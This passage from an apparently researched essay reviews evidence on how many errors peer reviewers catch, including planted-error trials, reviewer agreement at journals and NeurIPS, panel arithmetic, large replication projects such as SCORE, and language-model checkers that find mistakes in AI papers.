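Mentoring has done no better, although the evidence is limited. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017), Wong, Strowd and colleagues asked 78 trainee neurologists to review up to five manuscripts, each with ten planted errors. Half of the trainees had a mentor who was supposed to discuss each review with them. Only 44 trainees reviewed the final manuscript, and the mentored ones did not write clearly better reviews. They also did no better on a test of statistics and research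 methods, and both groups scored lower at the end than at the beginning. Yet the mentored trainees felt they had learned considerably more about research methods. Most participants in the *BMJ* workshop had also expected their reviews to improve, so reviewers' own opinions are a poor guide to whether training works.

Journals have also tried giving reviewers a checklist. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a list probably have little or no effect on how complete the published papers are. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled earlier trials and also found no benefit from checklists. They did find that manuscripts improved when a journal added a statistician as a reviewer. That finding comes from two trials with about a hundred manuscripts in total, and the researchers scored how well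 each final manuscript reported its study, not how many errors the statistician caught.

A more demanding checklist worked much better. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested COBPeer, an online tool that covers eight areas in which reports of clinical trials are often incomplete, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms they observed. Reviewers must answer a yes-or-no question about each required detail and check whether the main outcome in the manuscript matches the one the researchers registered. Researchers who switch outcomes after seeing their data can make a lucky result look like one they had planned to test.

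Chauvin and colleagues recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After a short online course, each used the tool on one manuscript and was told to take no more than half an hour. All 119 manuscripts had already gone through ordinary review at a medical journal and been published, so the team could compare the beginners' assessments with all the first-round comments from the journal's reviewers. Pairs of experienced specialists decided what each manuscript was missing.

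| | Beginners with COBPeer | All of the journal's reviewers together |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, incomplete reporting | 86% | 20% |
| False-positive rate, incomplete reporting | 39% | 23% |
| Detection rate, switched main outcome | 61% | 11% |
| False-positive rate, switched main outcome | 23% | 2% |

The beginners found far more of the real problems than the journals' reviewers did, but they also raised more false alarms. Overall, they judged 6.4 of the nine areas correctly, compared with 5.0 for the reviewers.

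The journals' reviewers raised a concern about 20% of the areas that were incompletely reported and 23% of those that were completely reported, so their concerns were almost no help in telling the two apart. This may be partly because the specialists counted an area as incomplete only if the gap would seriously hinder someone combining the results of many trials, and reviewers can have other good reasons to ask for more detail. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another set of randomised trials in which reviewers also identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies.

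COBPeer's success suggests that reviewers miss many problems because they don't look for them, not because the problems are hard to see. The beginners had less experience than the journals' reviewers, but they had a single task and had to answer every question. A reviewer who gets a reminder email can skim the list while also judging the paper's importance and originality.

But these were real omissions, not planted errors, and omissions are comparatively easy to check for. A reviewer can confirm that a paper describes its method of randomisation without knowing whether the method was any good. Someone also has to know in advance what to put on the checklist. Medical researchers have had decades to agree on what a trial report should contain, and a checklist would be harder to write for a new type of experiment.

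### From planted errors to ordinary review

The planted-error experiments may undercount what reviewers notice, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list every other error. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a paper with eight planted errors in the *BMJ* experiment without knowing it was a test. She recalled in a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education* that her review listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list if the editors wanted one, but they never asked. She suspected that many other reviewers had done the same.

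Stopping early must have lowered the counts somewhat, and Schroter and colleagues accept that it may have happened in their trial too. It is unlikely to explain most of the missed errors. If it did, reviewers who recommended rejection should have reported the fewest errors, since they had a reason to stop early. But they reported more errors than the others, both at the *BMJ* and at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Reviewers who ask for a revision have every reason to mention a serious problem, because it could otherwise stay in the paper. In the fictitious migraine trial, the reviewers who asked for a revision still found only 30% of the major errors.

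Biased randomisation is also the kind of flaw that a reviewer would include in even a very short list, yet up to 40% of the reviewers who rejected the *BMJ* papers did not mention it. Some may have noticed it and thought another fatal flaw was enough to reject the paper, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

Greenhalgh's broader complaint was that the *BMJ*'s editors treated review as a technical search for errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement. This is a fair criticism of using detection rates to judge everything reviewers do, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a published result is safe to rely on.

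The artificial setting could have affected the results in either direction. Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial knew the papers were part of a study, which may have made them more careful or less willing to spend time on them. Some searched for the topic and found the original published article. A few of these assumed the paper must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. In the earlier *BMJ* experiment, one group received the paper in the usual way without knowing about the study. Godlee and colleagues report a combined average of 1.9 weaknesses for this group and a comparable group who did know, close to the averages for everyone else. This suggests that knowing about the study did not make a large difference.

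The reviewers who took part were probably better than average. Those who dropped out of the training trial after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, and fewer of them had recommended rejection. The roughly half of the *BMJ*'s reviewers who never joined the trial may also have been less diligent, though nobody measured their performance.

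On the other hand, the papers were not matched to reviewers' specialities. Schroter and colleagues chose subjects such as medical records and communication, which are relevant to doctors in every field, so that hundreds of people could review the same paper. An editor would normally look for a reviewer who works on the topic. Spotting errors of context takes knowledge of earlier research, so such a reviewer might catch more of them than the trial's reviewers, who were especially likely to miss them. Knowing the topic would probably help less with a fault in the randomisation.

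A bigger uncertainty is whether the results apply outside medicine and to review as it works today. The experiments on planted major errors date from 1998 to 2008, and the latest orthopaedic one from 2016. Many reviewers now use large language models, which may help some find errors and encourage others to read less closely.

No published experiment appears to measure how many planted errors human reviewers find in machine-learning papers. Researchers have recently started planting errors in papers again, but mainly to test AI reviewers. The AI conference AAAI ran a large trial of AI-written reviews, in which the organisers tested their AI reviewer on papers with planted errors but asked the human participants only for their opinions of the reviews (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, also tested AI systems, using errors planted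 in psychology papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar test in astrophysics and machine learning.

Two other recent studies of human reviewers did not plant errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed the comments in human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. This can show whether a comment is correct, but not which serious errors every reviewer missed. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) comes closer to computational research. It compares AI reviews with those that graduate students wrote about 72 data-analysis projects from a course. The students often overlooked implementation errors in their classmates' analyses and invalid methods of drawing conclusions from the data. However, they were not experienced reviewers.

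Machine-learning reviewers might do better or worse than the medical ones. A reviewer with mathematical training can check a proof line by line, and some authors provide code that a reviewer could run. But conference rules allow reviewers to skip the appendices and code, and many reviewers are still students. Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent just under two hours on each paper, according to Bruce and colleagues, which is similar to the two to three hours usually assumed for a conference review.

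### A range for one reviewer

The planted-error experiments gave the following results. The percentages are averages per reviewer.

| Experiment | Planted errors | Reviews | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major | 203 | about 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 weaknesses | 221 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, without training | 9 major in each of three papers | up to 522 per paper | 24–30% |
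| Schroter and colleagues, after training | 9 major in each of two papers | part of the same trial | 33–37% |
| Leopold and colleagues | 5 subtle | 210 | 8% (positive result), 17% (no difference) |
| Okike and colleagues | 5 subtle | 119 | under 20% |

One reviewer probably reports about 30% of the major errors in a paper, with a range of 25% to 35%. The experiments behind this estimate gave consistent results, but they took place at only two journals. Reviewers probably notice a few more errors than they report, because some stop listing them once they have decided to reject the paper. For subtle errors in a paper that otherwise looks good, a rate of 10% to 20% is more realistic, and it may be even lower when the paper reports a success.

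The 30% estimate applies to experienced reviewers who spend a few hours on a report of a medical study without a list of specific things to check. It covers faults in the design, analysis or conclusions that a reader can see in the text, but not errors that exist only in the code or data. Applying it to a machine-learning paper is an extrapolation from medicine, and a test with errors planted in such papers could easily change the figure.

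## How far reviewers agree, and what extra reviewers add

A reviewer reports about 30% of the major errors in a paper, but papers usually have more than one reviewer. How much the others add depends on whether they notice different errors. Most studies of groups of reviewers measure how often they reach the same verdict, which is only indirect evidence about the errors they miss.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

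Two reviewers who decided by coin toss would agree half the time, so raw agreement can mislead. In a small example from *Beyond journals and peer review* (2013), a conference organiser sent each of 58 papers to two reviewers. Of the 116 reviews, 69 rated the paper good and 47 rated it bad, and the two reviewers agreed on 29 papers, exactly half. If the organiser had assigned the same verdicts at random, each verdict would have had a 59.5% chance (69/116) of being good. Both verdicts would have been good for about 35% of papers and bad for about 16%, so the pairs would have agreed about 52% of the time, slightly more often than the real reviewers did.

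A statistic called Cohen's kappa puts this comparison into one number:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. For the 58 papers it is (0.50 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about −0.04. With so few papers, this doesn't rule out a modest amount of real agreement.

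For numerical scores, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers of the same paper. It would be 1 if all reviewers of the same paper gave it the same score, and 0 if their scores differed as much as scores for different papers.

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17, and the average intraclass correlation was 0.34, or 0.23 with a method that gives large studies more weight. Larger studies tended to find less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies are published mainly when they find high agreement. If so, the lower figure is nearer the truth. Agreement did not clearly differ between scientific fields, or between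 journals that hide authors' names from reviewers and those that don't.

Some researchers think kappa makes reviewers look worse than they are. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* examines a German journal and compares kappa with an alternative version of the statistic. It reports substantial agreement about acceptance but not about rejection, and argues that peer review's reputation for unreliability should be re-examined. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If two reviewers each accept 10 papers out of 100 but only two of the same ones, they agree on 84 papers. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is just 0.11. The 84% fairly describes how they treat submissions in general, but for someone relying on the accepted papers, it matters more that the second reviewer rejects eight of the ten papers the first accepts.

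### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers and area chair. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, ran the first experiment on 170 papers, 166 of which completed both reviews. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021. The 77% agreement that Leike finds encouraging comes from this second experiment.

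| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Rejected by both, or withdrawn | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021 each committee accepted about 200 papers, and 99 papers were on both lists, so about half of either list would have changed if the other committee had been in charge. The 23% rate of split decisions is lower because it also counts the 580 papers that neither committee accepted. If the committees had chosen at random, each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted. By either measure, the committees disagreed about a third less than they would have by chance, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.31 in 2014 and 0.35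 in 2021.

The figure of one half is uncertain, especially for the smaller experiment. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimate that a second committee in 2014 would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the papers the first committee accepted.

Lawrence (2015) explained in the talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* that a highly selective conference will look arbitrary on this measure even if its reviewers are only slightly inconsistent. When most submissions should be rejected, reviewers have many more chances to accept a paper wrongly than to reject one wrongly, and many papers are close to the cutoff. For example, in 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for the conference's top honours, a talk or a "spotlight", and the other recommended 25, but they had only three in common, which is hardly better than chance.

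Many of the split decisions were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that could go the other way, and if splits marked this way count as agreement, the rate of split decisions in 2021 falls from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs and their senior colleagues the other committee's reviews and asked what they thought. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

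Some of the splits matter more here because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had not, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the paper had a fatal flaw, and it rejected four papers for that reason after one committee had accepted them. That is a small share of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted, but the count leaves out any flaws that both committees missed.

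Neither experiment was a perfect rerun. In 2014 the area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, although the reviewers did not. In 2021 some authors replied only to the committee that had given them better scores, which could have made the two committees more likely to disagree. They did this for 50 papers, but only two of those were accepted, so it cannot explain many of the 203 split decisions.

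Such experiments require many extra reviews, and NeurIPS has not published another since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead simulated how often two committees would disagree, using the public scores of about 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over the period, although submissions grew 24-fold. These estimates are probably a little low, because the method gives 21.9% under conditions like those of NeurIPS 2021, where the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors had not withdrawn.

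### How much of a score is opinion

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to subjectivity in the scores. They fitted a model that splits each of about 6,000 scores from 2014 into the quality that all the paper's reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general tendency to score high or low, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. The first and third are almost equal, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that half of the variation in scores was subjective once the general tendency was removed. With the tendency included, the intraclass correlation is 1.28/2.79, or 0.46, which is higher than the average for journals.

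The personal share may be larger than half. Averaging several scores cancels out some of the personal opinion. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single score has a reliability of r (the intraclass correlation), the average of n scores has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r at 0.5 and three reviewers on each side, the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and move closer together, which would make the model overestimate how much of a score reflects a shared perception of quality. In 2021, the correlation between the committees' average scores was about 0.58 before any discussion. With three or four reviewers on each side, that implies an r of 0.25 to 0.31, close to the figures for journals.

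The same formula gives the number of reviewers needed for a steady average. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, use 0.75 as the usual threshold for good reliability. At the levels of agreement earlier studies found for grant applications, reaching it would take between 6 and 15 reviewers per application. At the journal average of 0.34, it would take about six. Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable tendencies of particular reviewers, so removing a few erratic reviewers would not reduce disagreement much.

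An average score can be consistent and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence compared scores with an outside measure of quality, the number of citations each paper had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable relationship with citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

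This fits Boudreau's conclusion from the field experiments, but the evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. A correlation of 0.22 is small, and the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Accepted papers also tend to have similar scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect among them. Citations measure influence, so a paper with a mistaken proof can still be highly cited.

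### Published papers, submitted again

The best-known test of consistency at journals is much older and smaller. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, replaced the names of the authors and institutions with invented ones, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, and 16 of the 18 reviewers recommended rejection, often for "serious methodological flaws".

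Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, described the study to 22 professors as if it were only a proposal and asked them to predict the results. On average, they expected the journals to detect 66% of the papers and to reject 42% of those they reviewed. The actual figures were 25% and 89%.

Critics have found several problems with the design. Armstrong notes that eight rejections out of nine is not significantly different from the journals' normal rejection rate of about 80%. Boudreau thinks invented institutions with names like "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential" would have made reviewers doubt much more than the authors' fame. The papers had aged, so their contribution may have seemed smaller and their references out of date. Some reviewers may have suspected that a paper was not new and rejected it without saying why. Peters and Ceci had also planned to resubmit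 rejected papers under famous names, which would have tested whether prestige could get them accepted, but they had to stop after editors discovered the study and institutions intervened.

If the journals had picked a fifth of papers at random to accept, they would have accepted at most one of the nine about 44% of the time. If each paper had had an even chance of surviving a second review, as at NeurIPS, that would have happened only about 2% of the time. So either these journals were much less consistent than NeurIPS, or something about the resubmissions counted against them. Armstrong thought the more likely explanation was bias against unknown authors and institutions. The one accepted paper had originally been submitted under the name of a real university, North Dakota, but so had one of the rejected papers.

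A larger study from the same period found more consistency. Boudreau reports that Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers assess 150 grant applications to the US National Science Foundation, half of which had been funded. The new average ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.66. They would have reversed the funding decision for 25–30% of the applications, many of which had originally been close to the funding line.

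For error detection, the most interesting part of Peters and Ceci's result is that the later reviewers gave methodological flaws as their reason. Either the flaws were real and serious, and the original reviewers had missed them or let them pass, or the later reviewers were raising false alarms. Nobody established which complaints were justified, so the study gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate.

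### Why disagreement is not inaccuracy

Reviewers can work well as a panel even if they agree on little, provided that the editor acts on every valid complaint. Suppose a paper has four serious errors. If one reviewer reports two of them and another reports the other two, they have no findings in common but together catch all four. If both report the same two, they agree perfectly but miss the other two.

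Several researchers have argued that high agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are reviewing well. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar's view that too much agreement is a sign of a badly chosen panel in which some reviewers are redundant. Hesselberg and colleagues note that very similar reviewers may miss the same things. Cortes and Lawrence point out that a conference could make its decisions perfectly consistent by accepting the papers with the most references.

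This doesn't show that most disagreement between reviewers helps uncover errors. At NeurIPS, many splits came from differences in taste or enthusiasm about borderline papers, which don't. The ethics flags from the 2021 experiment are closer to error detection, because reviewers had to notice a possible problem and report it. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three were on both lists. Together they flagged 42, nearly twice as many as either alone. However, reviewers were unsure what they were supposed to flag, and it is unclear how many of the 42 papers deserved it.

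Averaging scores, the usual way to combine reviews, also loses some of the benefit of extra reviewers. If one reviewer finds a broken proof, two enthusiastic reviewers can still outweigh that review. When the goal is to catch errors, one well-supported objection should be enough to delay a paper, whatever the other reviewers think of it.

### The arithmetic of panels

The simplest way to estimate what a panel catches is to assume that each reviewer has the same chance of reporting any error, regardless of what the others report. If that chance is 29%, as in the first round of the *BMJ* training trial, each reviewer misses an error 71% of the time. Three reviewers would all miss it 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 36% of the time, so together they would catch 64% of errors. Ten reviewers would catch 97%.

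But some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each error in one half of a set and only a 7% chance for each error in the other half. The average is still about 29%, so the average alone doesn't distinguish this case from the simple case, although the two give different results when reviewers work together.

| Reviewers | Errors caught if all are equally hard | Errors caught if half are easy and half are hard |
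|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% |
| 5 | 82% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 76% |
| 20 | over 99% | 88% |

Three reviewers catch 87.5% of the easy errors and about 20% of the hard ones. Ten catch nearly all the easy errors but only 52% of the hard ones, so almost every remaining error is hard. Matching the 97% in the simple case would take nearly forty reviewers. If the hard errors could not be seen in the manuscript, for example because they existed only in the code, no number of reviewers would catch more than 50% of all errors.

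For any mixture of easy and hard errors, a panel catches fewer errors on average than the simple calculation predicts. Differences in skill between reviewers do not have the same effect. If an editor picks reviewers at random and all errors are equally hard, a panel of strong and weak reviewers catches the same share on average as a panel of typical ones.

The figures of 50% and 7% are invented, but real errors also differ in how often reviewers catch them. The *BMJ* reviewers, for instance, caught biased randomisation more often than errors of context. The COBPeer study is more direct evidence of the limits of real panels. All of a manuscript's reviewers together mentioned only a fifth of the reporting gaps. But reviewers may not think omissions are worth mentioning, so this figure may not apply to mistakes in the analysis.

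Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. In the invented example from the start, a reviewer wrongly reported a serious error in 10% of sound papers. If false alarms are independent, at least one of three such reviewers would raise one for about 27% of sound papers, and at least one of ten would for 65%. It is better to have someone check each complaint, which takes time but is usually easier than finding the error, than to ignore complaints that only one reviewer makes. With three reviewers, ignoring those would cut false alarms to about 3% of sound papers, but the panel would then catch only 20% of errors even in the simple case, fewer than one reviewer working alone.

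Because hard errors limit how much a panel catches, adding a different kind of reviewer can help more than adding another similar one. Suppose that the hard half consists of statistical errors and that a statistician has a 50% chance of catching each of them but ignores everything else. Two ordinary reviewers and the statistician would catch 66% of all errors, compared with 54% for three ordinary reviewers and 64% for five. The statistician would often disagree with the other two about what was wrong with a paper, which would lower the panel's score in a study of reviewer agreement.

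## How much published research fails when it is repeated

Even many reviewers reading the same manuscript cannot see a mistake in the authors' code or tell that a result was a fluke. Researchers can find such problems by repeating the work, as they have for hundreds of published papers over the past fifteen years. In the social sciences, where the largest projects took place, about half of the positive findings tested again on new data did not replicate.

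Researchers now use separate terms for three ways of repeating a study. A result is *reproducible* if the same analysis of the same data produces it again. If it isn't, somebody made a mistake or described the analysis too vaguely to follow. A result is *robust* if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar answer, and *replicable* if it appears again when somebody tests the same question on new data. For example, a result calculated correctly from an unlucky sample is reproducible but probably won't replicate.

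### The early projects

*Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015) made replication a public issue. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. The effects were on average half as large as the original ones, and according to The New York Times (2026), the results matched only 39% of the time.

Other fields did only somewhat better. In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics, and 11 (61%) gave the same result. In 2018, Camerer's team repeated 21 social-science experiments from the prestigious journals *Nature* and *Science*, and 62% gave the same result, again with smaller effects (Grens, *Latest Effort to Replicate Psych Studies Yields 62 Percent Success*). A cancer biology project completed in 2021 repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and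 fewer than half gave the same result.

### New data: the SCORE replications

These projects were small, and each covered a single field or a few journals. A much larger programme, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), published its main results in April 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it in the hope of building AI systems that could score the credibility of published findings. To train and test such systems, 865 researchers collected claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social-science journals between 2009 and 2018, and checked some of the claims in several ways. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results.

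*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The replications used the original materials where possible, and other researchers reviewed each plan before the work began. The median replication had 545 observations, compared with 206 in the original studies.

Forty-nine percent of the papers replicated by the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. About 40% of the replications found no clear effect, and about 10% found a significant effect in the opposite direction. These figures weight each paper equally. The replication rate is 55% if each claim is weighted equally instead.

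The effects were also smaller in the replications. On the scale of a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so for a typical relationship that share fell from about 6% to about 1%. In four out of five papers, the effect was smaller in the replication than in the original.

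The headline figure depends a good deal on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different criteria and got replication rates from 29% to 75%, with a median of 49%. The strictest criterion required the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, which a real but exaggerated effect would often fail to do. The most lenient required the pooled evidence from the original and the replication to show an effect, so the original result counted as evidence for itself.

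The programme drew 1,500 eligible papers at random, but volunteers mostly chose studies that were practical to repeat, starting work on only 198 and finishing 164. The repeated studies were therefore not quite a random sample, and nobody knows whether expensive studies would have held up more or less often.

Psychology, which Bowkis and colleagues use as their example of a field that corrects its errors poorly, doesn't stand out in SCORE, where its replication rate was 49%. The other fields ranged from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but the education figure comes from only 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. There is also little sign that replication rates are improving. Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, compared 31 replication projects in psychology, psychiatry, behavioural ecology and the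 social sciences and found no overall trend over time. They also suspect that replication projects tend to report more extreme results, which would be the bias these projects were set up to study.

### The same data: errors and choices in the analysis

Much of the research in SCORE could not be checked. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get it from the original researchers for only 24%. For some of the others, they rebuilt the dataset from public sources such as census records. They tested 143 papers in total.

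A result counted as precisely reproduced if every number matched, and as approximately reproduced if every number was within 15% of the published one and any p-value was within 0.05. Of the papers, 54% were precisely reproducible and 74% were at least approximately reproducible.

Most of the failures came from papers with missing materials. When the authors had shared both data and code, 77% of papers were precisely reproducible and 91% at least approximately. When the analysts had to rebuild the dataset, the figures were 11% and 38%. Some of those papers may be correct but too vague to follow. Authors who share data and code may be more careful than average, so the 91% probably overstates how reproducible the literature is as a whole.

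In a more recent audit, the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published work, arranged for 67 teams to look for mistakes in 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 58% of the articles were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. From the raw data, 37% could not be reproduced even in part. Problems usually arose in the steps before the main analysis, such as cleaning the data and deciding whom to exclude, and authors were less likely to share the materials for those steps.

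The teams found at least one coding error or inconsistency in the reported statistics in 63% of the articles. Most of these problems were minor, but in about 40% of the affected articles, or roughly a quarter of all those examined, at least one could have changed the estimates, their statistical significance or their interpretation. All the articles had passed peer review at a leading journal. Brodeur and colleagues think journals could have caught many of these problems before publication, and suggest that they ask authors for their data and code during revision.

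Language models have made this kind of check much cheaper. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a model rerun the published data and code of 4,452 articles from five economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%). A discrepancy may be tiny or confined to an appendix, so this figure isn't an error rate. It suggests that small mismatches between papers and their code are normal even where journals publish the code.

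Even an analysis without mistakes can depend on choices that another expert would have made differently. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Balazs Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave the original data for each claim to at least five analysts, who independently decided how to test it. The reanalysis found an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 34% of cases, and within 0.2 standard deviations in 57%.

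The conclusions varied less than the numerical results. Analysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2%. Reviewers normally see only the analysis the authors chose to report, so they cannot tell from the manuscript whether a different analysis would have removed the effect.

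SCORE researchers compared these checks and found that their results were only weakly related, according to the Center for Open Science. Rerunning code costs far less than collecting new data, but a developer who confirms that an AI agent's code gives the reported numbers learns rather little about whether the finding would appear again in a new experiment.

### Errors in published AI papers

SCORE did not cover machine learning, and researchers get little credit for repeating AI experiments. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told an audience at Yale about repeating an AI paper's experiments and failing to match its results. A journal rejected the report of the failed replication as not novel enough, according to The New York Times.

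The best evidence on AI papers comes from *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which used a checker built from the language model GPT-5 to search the papers' text for mistakes. One copy of the model read a paper and listed objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, an invalid proof step or a table that contradicted the text. Another copy removed likely false alarms from the list. The researchers told both to ignore matters of opinion, including whether the experiments were well designed.

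The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and at least one mistake in 99% of them. More than half of the mistakes were in the mathematics. Most were minor, such as a slip in notation, but the checker marked some as potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. It flagged at least one of these in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers.

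To test these counts, the researchers themselves examined all 316 possible mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a *precision* (share of flags that were correct) of 83%. Many of the false alarms came from formulas that were garbled when software converted the papers to text. The team also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates applied to the whole sample, the average paper would contain about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60, or 6.5, objective mistakes. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

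The number of papers with a substantive error is harder to estimate. Of the 76 confirmed mistakes that the checker had marked as substantive, the human readers agreed that 62 were. If its substantive flags are false alarms as often as its other flags, then about two thirds of them are both real and substantive. Across the three venues, 27% of papers had such a flag, which suggests that the checker found a real substantive error in around a fifth of all papers. The true share is probably higher, since the checker missed many planted errors and called another 24 mistakes minor that the readers judged to be substantive. But "substantive" is used fairly broadly here, and includes errors such as overstating the size of a dataset a hundredfold, which would mislead readers without necessarily affecting the results.

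Other errors are more damaging. A 2021 ICLR paper contained a false theorem, which a human reader disproved with two graphs, each with two unconnected points. In a 2020 ICLR paper, one invalid step in a derivation undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Both mistakes were in an appendix.

These errors were visible in the papers, unlike bugs in unpublished code, so they are direct evidence that conference reviewers let through mistakes they could have seen, although the conferences do not require reviewers to read the appendices. The problem also seems to be growing, as the average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Part of the rise could be because the files came to include longer appendices, but Bianchi and colleagues still found an increase when they gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper.

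### Why a failed replication does not prove that review failed

Some of the original findings that did not replicate in SCORE may still be true, which is one reason it would be unfair to conclude that reviewers are wrong about half of the papers they accept.

A replication can miss a real effect by chance, especially if the effect is smaller than the original study reported. Original effects tend to be exaggerated, because journals prefer significant results. In a sample of 200 SCORE papers, about 90% of the 3,066 results that the team extracted were significant. The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but its chance of detecting a smaller effect was lower.

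This preference inflates effects. Suppose, for example, that the true correlation between two quantities is 0.10. A study with 206 observations, the median for the original papers, would have only about a 30% chance of a significant result. The correlation in its sample would have to be at least about 0.14 to be significant, so every significant study would overstate the effect. A replication with 545 observations would still miss the effect about 35% of the time, and the original claim would then count as a failure even though it was true but exaggerated.

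In a numerical study based on the features of the SCORE data, López-Nicolás (2026) found that the usual criteria could not reliably establish whether a replication had succeeded when sample sizes were typical of an original study and its replication. One original study and one replication often do not contain enough information to show whether the replication succeeded.

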